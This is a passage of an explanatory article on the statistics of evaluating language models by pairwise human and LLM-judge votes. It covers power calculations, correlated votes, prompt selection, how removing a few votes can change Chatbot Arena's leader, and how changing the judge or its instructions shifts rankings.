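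In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warned about this before chatbot leaderboards existed. They collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a language-processing conference, in which people had rated the outputs of a new model and a baseline. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. A third of the experiments didn't state how many ratings each item received.

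They then simulated such studies, using the variation between raters and items in several large datasets. They made two estimates of that variation, and the higher one was typical of most of the datasets. With that estimate, three raters and 100 items gave too little power to detect differences between models smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Card and colleagues also point out that significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the difference, and sometimes get its direction wrong. Suppose that A's true share is 54.1% and many labs each collect 100 decisive votes. A lab needs at least 60 votes for one model to get a significant result. About one lab in seven will get one, nearly always in A's favour, and those labs will report an average share of about 62%, which triples A's margin even though their calculations are correct. If only significant results are published, readers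 will see only the exaggerated ones.

### Close pairs on Arena

Lee applied the rule to the 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. At the median margin of 0.32, separating two models requires only 26 votes. But six pairs (17.6%) had margins of at most 0.10. Their median margin was 0.072, which requires 506 votes, more than the 500 or fewer that Lee says a pair on Arena typically gets. The 17.6% is a rough estimate because there are so few pairs, and its 95% interval would run from about 8% to 34% even if the pairs were independent.

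Lee also found margins of at most 0.10 in 14.2% of comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a set of votes on generated images, and in 41% of those in BigCodeArena, where people can run the code that models write. Lee takes the 41% as a sign that code is hard to compare even when people can see whether it works. But both analyses include comparisons with as few as 10 votes. If two models are equally good, 10 votes will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, which gives a margin above 0.10. The shares therefore depend partly on how many votes each comparison received, so we can't compare them directly with Arena's 17.6%.

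### Did MT-Bench's questions produce larger margins?

Lee says that preference margins are larger on MT-Bench than on Arena because curated questions reduce the variation between prompts. The published figures don't support the claim about margins:

| | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin (95% interval) | 0.321 (0.216–0.371) | 0.285 (0.181–0.403) |
| 10th percentile of the margins | 0.082 (0.057–0.186) | 0.047 (0.007–0.230) |
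| Pairs with a margin of at most 0.10 | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| Variance between prompts | 0.102 | 0.066 |
| Variance within prompts | 0.000 | 0.015 |

MT-Bench's margins are slightly smaller, and the intervals overlap widely. MT-Bench does better than Arena in another of Lee's analyses, which draws the same number of votes from every pair. But the sample count suggests that this analysis covers about 146 Arena pairs instead of 34, so it compares different sets of models.

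The last two rows come from pairs of models that had votes in both datasets. For each pair, Lee calculated one model's win rate on every prompt and the variance of those win rates. The variance was about 1.5 times as high on Arena as on MT-Bench, and Lee concludes that curated questions remove noise.

The number of votes per prompt could account for much of this ratio. Arena almost never compares the same two models twice on the same prompt, so the win rate on each prompt is either 0% or 100%. With one vote per prompt, the variance within prompts is zero, and disagreement between raters counts as variation between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes on each question, so some of this disagreement counts as variation within prompts. Adding the two rows gives a total variance of 0.102 for Arena and 0.081 for MT-Bench, a ratio of about 1.3. The total variance of decisive votes is *p*(1 − *p*),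 where *p* is the win rate, so a lower variance just means a larger margin and can't explain why margins might differ.

### Spending votes on the prompts that separate the models

Lee proves that, in the worst case, focusing on the prompts where two models differ most can't save substantially more votes than dividing votes among the kinds of prompt in proportion to how common each kind is. Any other division gives some kind of prompt fewer votes than its share, and the models might differ on that kind.

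The plan can work when a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference. Lee's two-stage method collects a few votes on every kind, keeps the 10% to 30% of kinds with the largest squared margins, and uses the remaining votes on those. Lee tested it on votes sampled from those people had already cast. On Arena, with prompts grouped by features such as language, the method didn't help on average and sometimes reduced power. On MT-Bench, it raised the average power from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both figures are barely above 5%, the rate at which studies would find a significant difference between two equal models.

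The method also changes what is measured, because its final test uses only votes on the prompts it kept. A could beat B in that test even if B wins more often across all prompts.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. The method first fixes the mix of prompts that the result should describe. An LLM then predicts which prompts will produce a clear preference. The method samples those prompts more often and weights the evidence to correct for the uneven sampling.

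Their test works like a series of bets. Two gamblers start with one unit each, and one bets that people prefer model A while the other bets that they prefer model B. The comparison ends when either gambler has 20 units. Checking an ordinary test after every vote would produce too many false positives, but a gambler who bets on the worse model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Combined with a sorting algorithm that chooses which models to compare, the test produced accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full number of evaluations.

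The choice of prompts probably explains only part of that saving. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give an example in which a model wins 90% of the votes on one prompt and 60% on another, equally common one. Their formula implies that, even with perfect predictions, choosing prompts well gathers evidence only about 10% faster than drawing them at random. If the win rates were 90% and 20%, the gain would be about 50%. These gains don't contradict Lee's theorem, which assumes that nobody knows where the models differ, because the LLM's predictions supply some of that knowledge. The method treats every vote as a preference for one model or the other, although ties made up about a fifth of the Arena votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed.

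### Five raters on each of 200 prompts

So far, we have treated each vote as independent. That is reasonable when every vote has its own prompt and its own rater, but in many studies several raters see the same two answers. If A's answer contains an obvious mistake, most raters will choose B's. Their votes are good evidence of which of these two answers people prefer, but much weaker evidence of which model will do better on the next prompt.

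Suppose that *m* raters vote on each prompt, each vote has variance σ², and two votes on the same prompt have correlation ρ. The sum of the votes on one prompt then has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the votes were independent. Statisticians call it the design effect, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Confidence intervals widen by the square root of this factor.

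Now suppose that the 1,000 votes in the running example came from five raters on each of 200 prompts, with a correlation of 0.3. The variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, so the votes are worth only 1,000/2.2, or about 455, independent ones. The standard error of the half-win rate rises from 1.36 points to 2.01:

| | 95% interval for A's half-win rate | Test statistic Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent votes | 50.3% to 55.7% | 2.21 |
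| Five votes on each of 200 prompts | 49.1% to 56.9% | 1.49 |

A still has 400 wins to B's 340, but the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.14).

A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, though a plausible one. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when language models mention people by name, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers, 20 to each of 120 prompts, carried as much information as 407 independent ones. A study of votes should measure its own correlation, because this one comes from models' answers rather than people's votes.

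Lee checked Arena's votes for this problem and found almost no effect, as we should expect with one vote per prompt. This result is not evidence that MT-Bench is free of the problem.

Prompts can also be related to each other. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates many questions from each template. When 100 questions came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation of scores across draws of templates was 9.2 points, but the usual formula gave a standard error of about 3.4. Drawing the questions from fewer templates reduced the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score from 99% to 54%.

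### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

The wider interval includes both a half-win rate of 49.1%, which would put B slightly ahead, and one of 56.9%, which would give A a lead of about 48 Elo points. It therefore doesn't show that A and B are equally good, which would require an equivalence test.

Lee recommends reporting the smallest margin that a study could reliably detect. With five votes on each of 200 prompts, this study had 90% power only if A's true half-win rate was at least 56.5%, or 3.24 standard errors above 50%. Readers can then see that the study would probably have missed a lead of three points. Low power explains why a study might have missed a difference, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

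### More prompts or more raters

To learn which model wins more often from a fixed number of votes, it is best to use each prompt only once. In the table, A's half-win rate is fixed at 53% and the correlation at 0.3, and votes on different prompts are assumed to be independent.

| Design | Total votes | Worth in independent votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 rater each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50.3–55.7% |
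| 200 prompts, 5 raters each | 1,000 | 455 | 49.1–56.9% |
| 100 prompts, 10 raters each | 1,000 | 270 | 47.9–58.1% |
| 400 prompts, 5 raters each | 2,000 | 909 | 50.2–55.8% |
| 200 prompts, 25 raters each | 5,000 | 610 | 49.6–56.4% |

Doubling the number of prompts makes A's lead significant again, but using five times as many raters on the same prompts does not, and no number of raters would. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that correlated ratings of one item are worth at most 1/ρ independent ratings, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 3.3 independent votes per prompt, or 667 for 200 prompts, and the interval would still start at 49.7%, below 50%.

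The limit is even tighter when an LLM judge rates the same item repeatedly. The study had language models mark each answer ten times on VerifyBench, a test of whether models can recognise correct answers, and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among the repeated ratings. Ten ratings therefore gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

New prompts cost money as well, because someone has to write them and raters have to read them. If preparing a prompt costs as much as *c* votes, the most economical number of raters per prompt is

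$$m = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If the correlation is 0.3 and a prompt costs as much as four votes, this gives about three raters per prompt. At least some prompts need two or more raters in any case, because a study with one vote per prompt can't measure the correlation or rater agreement.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) seem to recommend the opposite. They simulated two models and compared their outputs with human ratings of, for example, how toxic a comment is. One model's ratings followed the same distribution as the humans', and the other's were slightly distorted. When they measured the average distance from the mean human rating, even 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few to detect the distortion. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item.

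The result reversed when the metric was the number of items on which one model was closer to the human ratings than the other, and adding items then helped more than adding raters. Suppose one model's error on an item is 0.10 and the other's is 0.12. If an extra rating changes the first error to 0.11, the average distance changes but the winner on that item doesn't.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to categorical ratings, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 ratings per item. Measures that use the full spread of opinion benefited more from extra raters. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend collecting more items to compare models with the majority view, and more raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

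Pairwise votes are closest to the counts of wins, so the advice to add items fits the calculation above. The match isn't exact, because the simulations compare models with human ratings, whereas voters choose between two answers. The simulations also assume that ratings of different items are independent, meaning that no rater's habits carry over from one item to the next. That assumption fails for a small panel, such as the seven readers in the short-story study. *Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI evaluation, notes that more items don't help if the problem is disagreement between raters.

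### What a set of prompts stands for

An interval also depends on which prompts the result is meant to describe. If researchers want to know which model wins on only MT-Bench's 80 questions, the votes are the only source of variation, and more raters will narrow the interval. If they want to know which model would win on other questions of the same kind, the 80 questions are a sample. With a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same question, the votes can never be equivalent to more than 80/0.3, or about 267, independent votes, however many people vote. By Lee's rule, that is just enough to detect a win rate of 60%.

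Claims about new subjects are even harder to support. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, which has about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001, but with so many questions per subject, it nearly doubled the number of questions needed. For one pair of models, whose difference came mainly from a few subjects, the number rose by a factor of 31.5.

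Arena's prompts have a different limitation, because they represent the people who choose to visit the site. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted the prompts from 135,634 Arena votes by topic, using votes from April to July 2025 that covered 53 models. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and related AI topics, and versions of the question about how many *r*s are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times.

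More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings. Voters picked a winner on 79% of these, compared with 72.5% of all prompts. Jung and colleagues suspect that many of those choices were arbitrary, although people may have preferred one model's tone. Either way, the greetings have little effect on an overall comparison because they make up less than 1% of the votes. Even if voters chose at random on every greeting, a study would need only about 1.5% more votes to compensate.

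The large share of programming prompts can matter much more. Suppose that A's half-win rate against B is 62% on programming and 49.1% on everything else. If 30% of prompts concern programming, A's overall rate is 53%, as in the running example. In MT-Bench, 10 of the 80 questions are about coding, and with that share A's overall rate would be 50.7%. For someone who never writes code, B is slightly better. More votes on the same mix of prompts would only make the 53% estimate more precise.

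### Rankings that change with the prompt

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, estimated such differences from Arena's public set of about 140,000 votes. They chose ten models and used ten labels that Arena attaches to prompts, such as "code" and "creativity". Their version of the Bradley-Terry model gives model *i* a base score and adds an amount for each label on the prompt:

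$$s_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + \sum_{k=1}^{10} x_k\,\beta_{ik}$$

Here *x*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the prompt has label *k* and 0 otherwise. They calculated intervals for the differences between scores and converted them into intervals for each model's rank. These are some of the estimated ranks for prompts with a single label, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Code | Math | Creativity | Specificity |
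|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) |
| Amazon Nova | 10 (9–10) | 9 (7–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) |

The contrast was greatest for prompts with several labels. Grok-4 ranked last on a mix representing complex coding tasks and first on a creative mix, and each interval contained only the rank given. Qwen-Max ranked second on the coding mix and ninth on the creative one. The choice between these two models therefore depends on the prompts, whereas Amazon Nova did poorly on nearly all of them.

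Many of the other differences are uncertain. On math prompts, for example, the intervals for Qwen-Max, Grok-4 and ChatGPT-4o are all 1 to 7. The method also assumes the effects of labels add up, so "code" changes a model's score by the same amount whatever other labels the prompt has. The intervals don't allow for errors in that assumption. The assumption matters most for unusual combinations of labels, such as "specificity" alone.

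Avelar Menendez and colleagues also studied prompt length, using about 55,000 earlier votes and five models. For prompts of fewer than 14 tokens (words or parts of words), a 2023 version of GPT-4 was clearly first and Vicuna-7B clearly last. For prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, every model's interval covered all five ranks. The researchers assumed that each model's score changes linearly with length, and the data couldn't establish how the slopes differed, so the uncertainty grows as prompts get longer. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the models are equally good at long prompts.

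### Rewording the same questions

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also change the rankings. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three versions of its prompts, from generic to specific, and scored the answers automatically. Some models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.683, so two versions disagreed on the order of roughly 16% of model pairs on average. Most of the changes were in the middle of the ranking, and the best and worst groups stayed separate.

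In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) tried to improve a ranking by rewording prompts. GPT-5.2 wrote four paraphrases of each MT-Bench question, giving 400 prompts in all. Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and an open model called M-Prometheus-14B, compared the answers of all 190 pairs of 20 models on every prompt. For each prompt, the researchers counted the cycles in the judge's verdicts, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In each subject, they kept the half of the prompts with the fewest cycles, then ranked the models with the half-win rule.

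They measured how far each ranking was from Arena's, on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 the reverse:

| Prompts used | GPT-5 as judge | Prometheus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One wording of each question | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| All five wordings | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| The prompts with the fewest cycles | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| The same, but at most two wordings of each question | 0.070 | 0.076 |

Using all five wordings helped slightly, and removing prompts with many cycles helped more. But with GPT-5 as the judge, the gain from removing prompts disappeared when the researchers kept at most two wordings of each question. So some of the improvement may come from a few questions whose results happen to resemble Arena's ranking. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and consistency.

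Cycles aren't always errors. If three models have different strengths, a prompt that combines several tasks could produce a cycle even with a perfect judge, and removing the cycle would hide those differences. Paraphrases don't broaden the set of questions. Five wordings of a question form a cluster, like five raters on one prompt, so an interval that treats the 400 prompts as independent would be too narrow.

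### Power against generality

Curated prompts can still increase power if they replace prompts that give raters no reason to prefer either answer. Suppose that A and B do equally well on half of all prompts, and A wins 58% of the decisive votes on the other half. If both halves produce equally many decisive votes, A's overall share is 54%, and a study needs about 1,640 decisive votes for 90% power. If the study uses only prompts from the second half, A's margin over 50% doubles and 410 decisive votes are enough.

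The 58% result applies to the selected prompts, while a user with ordinary prompts would see 54%. The selection can even change which model wins if it favours subjects where one model is strong. A curated set works well for checking whether a new training method improves a particular skill. Showing that people will generally prefer the new model requires prompts like the ones they will write, and usually more votes.

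Lee warns against using margins from a curated set to plan a study with open-ended prompts. In this example, researchers who did so would collect 410 votes instead of 1,640, and their chance of detecting A's lead would be about 37% instead of 90%.

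## Two votes that decide first place

A leaderboard puts one model first even when its lead is too small for the votes to establish. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. The two models are very similar versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released less than three months apart.

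### How to find the votes

The dataset contains about 1.65 billion possible pairs of votes. If refitting the scores took one second, trying every pair would take 52 years, and larger sets would be hopeless. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, devised a shortcut for studies in economics, which Huang and colleagues adapted to the Bradley-Terry model:

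1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Estimate each vote's influence, which is how much the gap between the two models would change without it.
3. Pick the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and add up their influences to predict the new gap.
4. If the prediction puts the other model ahead, remove those votes and refit all the scores to check.

Step 2 needs no refitting. Let *x*<sub>n</sub> be a list with 1 for the first model in vote *n*, −1 for the second and 0 for all others, and let *c* be the same kind of list for the two models whose order is in question. Removing vote *n* changes their gap by about

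$$-\,c^\top H^{-1} x_n\,(S_n - E_n), \qquad H = \sum_n E_n(1 - E_n)\,x_n x_n^\top,$$

where S − E is again the difference between the actual and expected result. This is a first-order approximation: it treats the effect of each vote as a straight line and assumes that the effects add up. To test a whole top five, the method compares models inside it with models outside it, starting with the closest pair. Checking both first place and the top five took under three minutes on a laptop with about 50,000 votes.

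The method's last step is an exact refit, so any set of votes that passes it does change the leader. But the approximation can overlook votes that have little influence individually and a lot together. A smaller set than the one it finds may therefore exist, and a ranking that seems robust may be fragile.

### Nine fragile leaders

Huang and colleagues tested nine datasets, including two from sport, and found a set of votes or games that changed the leader in every one. These are the results for eight of them:

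| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball, 50 teams | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | 24,069 | 61 | 0.25% |
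| ATP tennis, ten players | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the ninth, MT-Bench with an LLM judge, 40 removals were enough.

The basketball ranking is about as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, even though basketball results don't depend on raters who might vote carelessly. Close competition alone can therefore make first place fragile.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its expert raters and curated prompts. A simpler explanation is that its leader was further ahead. In an earlier version of the analysis, GPT-4 won 63% of its decisive votes against the runner-up on MT-Bench, compared with 55% for the Chatbot Arena leader. The shares in the table also exaggerate the contrast, because MT-Bench compares only six models and the Chatbot Arena data 64, so a much larger part of MT-Bench's votes involves the top two. An average model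 had about 1,100 votes on MT-Bench and 1,800 on Chatbot Arena. As a share of those votes, the removals come to about 8% on MT-Bench and 0.1% on Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench is still far more robust, but by a factor of about 75 instead of nearly 800.

The counts also depend on how analysts prepare the data. The earlier version dropped all ties, leaving 39,716 Chatbot Arena votes, and removing nine of them changed the leader. GPT-4-0125-preview initially ranked first in that version, so the treatment of ties seems to have decided which of the two models led. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports a similar search on much the same data. That search needed five removals for Chatbot Arena, 50 for Vision Arena and 179 for Webdev Arena, but the same 92 for MT-Bench.

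### Two losses to much weaker models

GPT-4-0125-preview lost both of the votes that Huang and colleagues removed. In one, a user asked how to make Python classes that people can install with pip. GPT-4 explained every step up to publishing the package, but the user preferred a shorter outline from Vicuna-13B, ranked 22nd, that broke off before the end. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4 suggested ten, including a compiler and a memory allocator. The student preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, which mostly listed AI applications with no particular connection to C++.

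GPT-4-0125-preview must have started second, because removing a model's losses can only raise its score. One passage of the paper, however, lists it as the original leader.

Upsets like these matter because a vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the prediction error, S − E. If the other scores stay fixed, removing one vote changes the model's score by about

$$-\frac{S - E}{\sum E(1 - E)},$$

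where the sum covers all the model's votes. Suppose that the sum is 200, a realistic figure for a strong model with 1,000 votes. Removing a loss to an equally good model raises its score by 0.5/200, or 0.4 Elo points. If the model had an 80% chance of winning, removing the loss raises its score by 0.8/200, or 0.7 points. Removing a win over the same weak opponent lowers the score by only 0.2 points, since the fit already expected that result.

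A top model can have a surprising loss to a much weaker model, but it can't have a surprising win because no model is much stronger. This explains why the two versions of the analysis removed different kinds of votes. To promote the runner-up, the method removed that model's most surprising losses. To demote GPT-4-0125-preview from first place, it removed nine of that model's wins over its closest rival, GPT-4-1106-preview. Lower-ranked models can also have surprising wins. For example, Qwen1.5-72B dropped out of the top five when the method removed three of its wins over GPT-4-1106-preview.

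The two votes may have been mistakes. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it rated them easy to tell apart and chose GPT-4's both times. Tamara Broderick, who worked on both the original method and the Arena analysis, suggests in MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention, but she stresses that nobody can know.

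But the method selects surprising votes, so the ones it finds will often look like mistakes, even in data with few mistakes. A model with an 80% chance of winning should still lose one vote in five. Any other loss to Vicuna-13B would have had the same influence as these two, because the fit uses only the names of the models and the result. Deleting these two votes as errors would also be unfair to GPT-4-1106-preview unless the analyst looked just as hard for its own unlucky losses.

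### Were the two models simply tied?

For the headline result, it is largely right to object that the two leaders were statistically tied, so almost any change could swap them. In the example above, removing two upset losses raises the model's score by 1.4 points, while the 95% interval for that score extends about 24 points either way. A lead that two votes can reverse means winning roughly 50.2% of decisive votes instead of 50%. Arena's rank spreads would normally show that either model could be first.

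The same objection applies to one of Broderick and colleagues' examples. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of 16,500 changed the estimated effect on business profits from negative to positive. But the original estimate was −4.55 dollars with a standard error of 5.88, so the study had not shown that the effect was negative.

Huang and colleagues also found that close rivals explain much of the fragility, but not all of it. When they took GPT-4-1106-preview out of the data, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. Without any of the models from second to fifth place, it required removing 63. Those 63 votes are still only 0.1% of the original votes, but they equal about 3.5% of an average model's votes.

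They also repeated the test on rankings built from confidence intervals, which treat models as tied when the votes can't separate them. Removing 29 of the 57,477 votes, or 0.05%, was enough to change the result. Intervals make a ranking less fragile, but removing a few votes can still push a lead below the threshold for significance. In the running example, A's lead of 400 wins to 340 is significant, with Z = 2.21. Putting B ahead would mean removing 61 of A's wins, but removing seven brings Z below 1.96, so A's lead is no longer significant.

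Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter test, counting a reversal only if the lower-ranked model's whole interval ended up above the other's. Across removals and other kinds of change to the data, this took on average 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of the two scores. The number of removals needed rose from 2 to 19 for the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena, and from 3 to 342 for those ranked 12th and 13th on Webdev Arena.

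Even this test doesn't show that the original intervals were wrong. If two models have split *n* decisive votes evenly, removing about 1.96√*n* of one model's wins makes the other look significantly better. That is 1.9% of 10,000 votes but only 0.2% of a million. But the new interval doesn't have its usual meaning, because someone chose which votes to remove based on who won them.

### Random resampling and worst-case removal

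A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the votes, whereas Huang and colleagues' test measures how much the result could change if someone removed the votes that support it most. A result can be secure by one measure but not by the other.

Broderick and colleagues compare the two using a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal, Δ, is the change needed to overturn the result, and the noise, σ, is the standard error multiplied by √*N*, where *N* is the number of observations. Then

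$$\text{significant if } \frac{\Delta}{\sigma} > \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{fragile if } \frac{\Delta}{\sigma} \le T_\alpha.$$

*T*<sub>α</sub> depends mainly on α, the share of the data that the test may remove. More data lowers the first threshold towards zero but leaves the second roughly unchanged.

With two models and no ties, the share of votes that must be removed to erase the lead is (W − L)/(W + L), or twice the preference margin. For A and B it is 60/740, about 8.1%, and removing one more vote would put B ahead. If the study had collected 100 times as many votes and A had won the same share, the interval would be one-tenth as wide, but the share to remove would still be 8.1%.

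In their slides, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang and colleagues cite a convention that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data overturns it. Suppose that A wins 504,000 of a million decisive votes against B. If the votes are independent, Z is 8, so A's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Removing 10,000 votes at random would reduce that lead from 8,000 votes to about 7,920, give or take 100. But removing 8,001 of A's wins, or 0.8% of all votes, would put B ahead, so the result fails the 1% test. The same is true whenever the leader's win rate is below 50.5%, however many people vote.

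That failure doesn't change the fact that A wins more often among voters like these. But it means B could have come first if a slightly different group of people had visited the site, or if the site had lost a few votes for reasons connected with the answers. Broderick and colleagues proposed the test because random resampling doesn't allow for such changes. They recommend keeping a fragile result but being more cautious about applying it to other populations.

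### What to make of a fragile first place

Ranking first in this dataset isn't a good reason for a buyer to choose GPT-4-1106-preview over GPT-4-0125-preview. Price, speed or a direct comparison on the buyer's own prompts would be a better reason. A lab also shouldn't use such a lead to announce that its model is the best.

The ranking as a whole was much less fragile than first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also chose votes to remove so as to disturb the order of all 64 Chatbot Arena models as much as possible. After 30 removals, the Kendall correlation with the original ranking was still about 0.994, so only about six of the 2,016 pairs of models had changed order. The fragility of first place also does not mean that anyone manipulated the votes.

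A model's first place can be robust without being deserved. If thousands of voters prefer longer answers, a model that writes them will stay first after a few votes are removed, even if its answers are less accurate.

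## Changing the LLM judge and losing the result

Removing votes tests how much a result depends on a few comparisons, but the remaining votes still come from the same voters. With LLM judges, researchers can also replace the voter by having another model compare the same answers. Han and Kim (2026) tried this with five judges in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Two of the judges agreed on which model was better in all 23 pairs of models in the main analysis. When a third judge replaced either of these two, only 8 of the 23 results held, and 6 reversed.

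### Five judges on the same 4,000 comparisons

The comparisons came from Arena's public set of about 140,000 votes and covered nine models in 33 pairs. Han and Kim kept only comparisons where the voter had picked a winner. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and could choose A, B or a tie.

Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, prompt and analysis before they requested the verdicts. They expected the judges to disagree with people on many individual comparisons but still rank the models in nearly the same order. This hypothesis required a median Cohen's kappa between judge and voter below 0.6 and a median Kendall correlation between their rankings above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, but the median correlation was only 0.67, so the hypothesis failed.

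| Judge | Kappa with voters | Correlation of rankings | Significant results (of 23 pairs) | Results that match the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |

The last two columns cover the 23 pairs for which the human votes also showed a significant winner. A researcher who used only Luna would have found 14 significant differences, and in half of them the voters preferred the other model.

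Han and Kim counted a result as replicated if two judges from different providers both found a significant difference in the same direction. Haiku and Flash-Lite replicated each other's results on all 23 pairs. Luna replicated 8 of Haiku's results, found a significant difference in the opposite direction on 6, and found no significant difference on the other 9. The counts are the same when Luna is compared with Flash-Lite.

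Replication made results more trustworthy on average. Among the three cheaper judges (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite), 80% of a single judge's results matched the voters', compared with 90% of results that two judges shared. The whole gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes. Checking Haiku and Flash-Lite against each other didn't help, because both contradicted the voters on the same pair. Luna did too, so judges from three providers agreed on a result opposite to the voters'.

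These findings depend heavily on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing the three Claude models' results, although they say the reason was logistical. A judge that matches Arena's voters isn't necessarily a better judge. Opus and Sonnet are larger models than Haiku but agreed with the voters less, perhaps because their verdicts depend more on correctness and less on presentation, though the study didn't test that explanation.

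### The same judge with different instructions

A result can also change when the judge stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge GPT-4.1 mini against o3-mini on 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard. Yorke combined two sets of criteria, two output formats and two task descriptions into eight setups, and ran each at least twice. A score of 50 means the two models are even, and a higher score favours GPT-4.1 mini.

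| Setup | Score | Prompts with a different outcome from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Default, three identical runs | 52.8, 54.0, 53.5 | 21.2% between runs |
| Adds a description of the task as coding assistance | 53.9 | 23.3% |
| Puts accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% |
| Asks for the verdict without reasoning | 49.4 | 41.6% |

GPT-4.1 mini was ahead of o3-mini in all four setups where the judge reasoned before its verdict, and very slightly behind in all four where the judge gave only a verdict. In the verdict-only version of the default setup, GPT-4.1 mini scored 49.4, which is too close to 50 to make o3-mini the winner. But the drop of 4.1 points from the default (interval 2.5 to 5.7) is more than chance would explain. The missing reasoning may not be the only cause, because the verdict-only version also left out the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors.

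When the judge stopped reasoning, only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Most of the changes were new ties, and the share of prompts that ended in a tie rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. A study's rule for ties would therefore affect its result much more when the judge doesn't reason.

Yorke set the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but identical runs still gave different outcomes on about a fifth of the prompts. Between the first two default runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 moved away, so the overall score changed by only about a point. That was enough to move GPT-4.1 mini between 7th and 11th place on a leaderboard with 27 other models.

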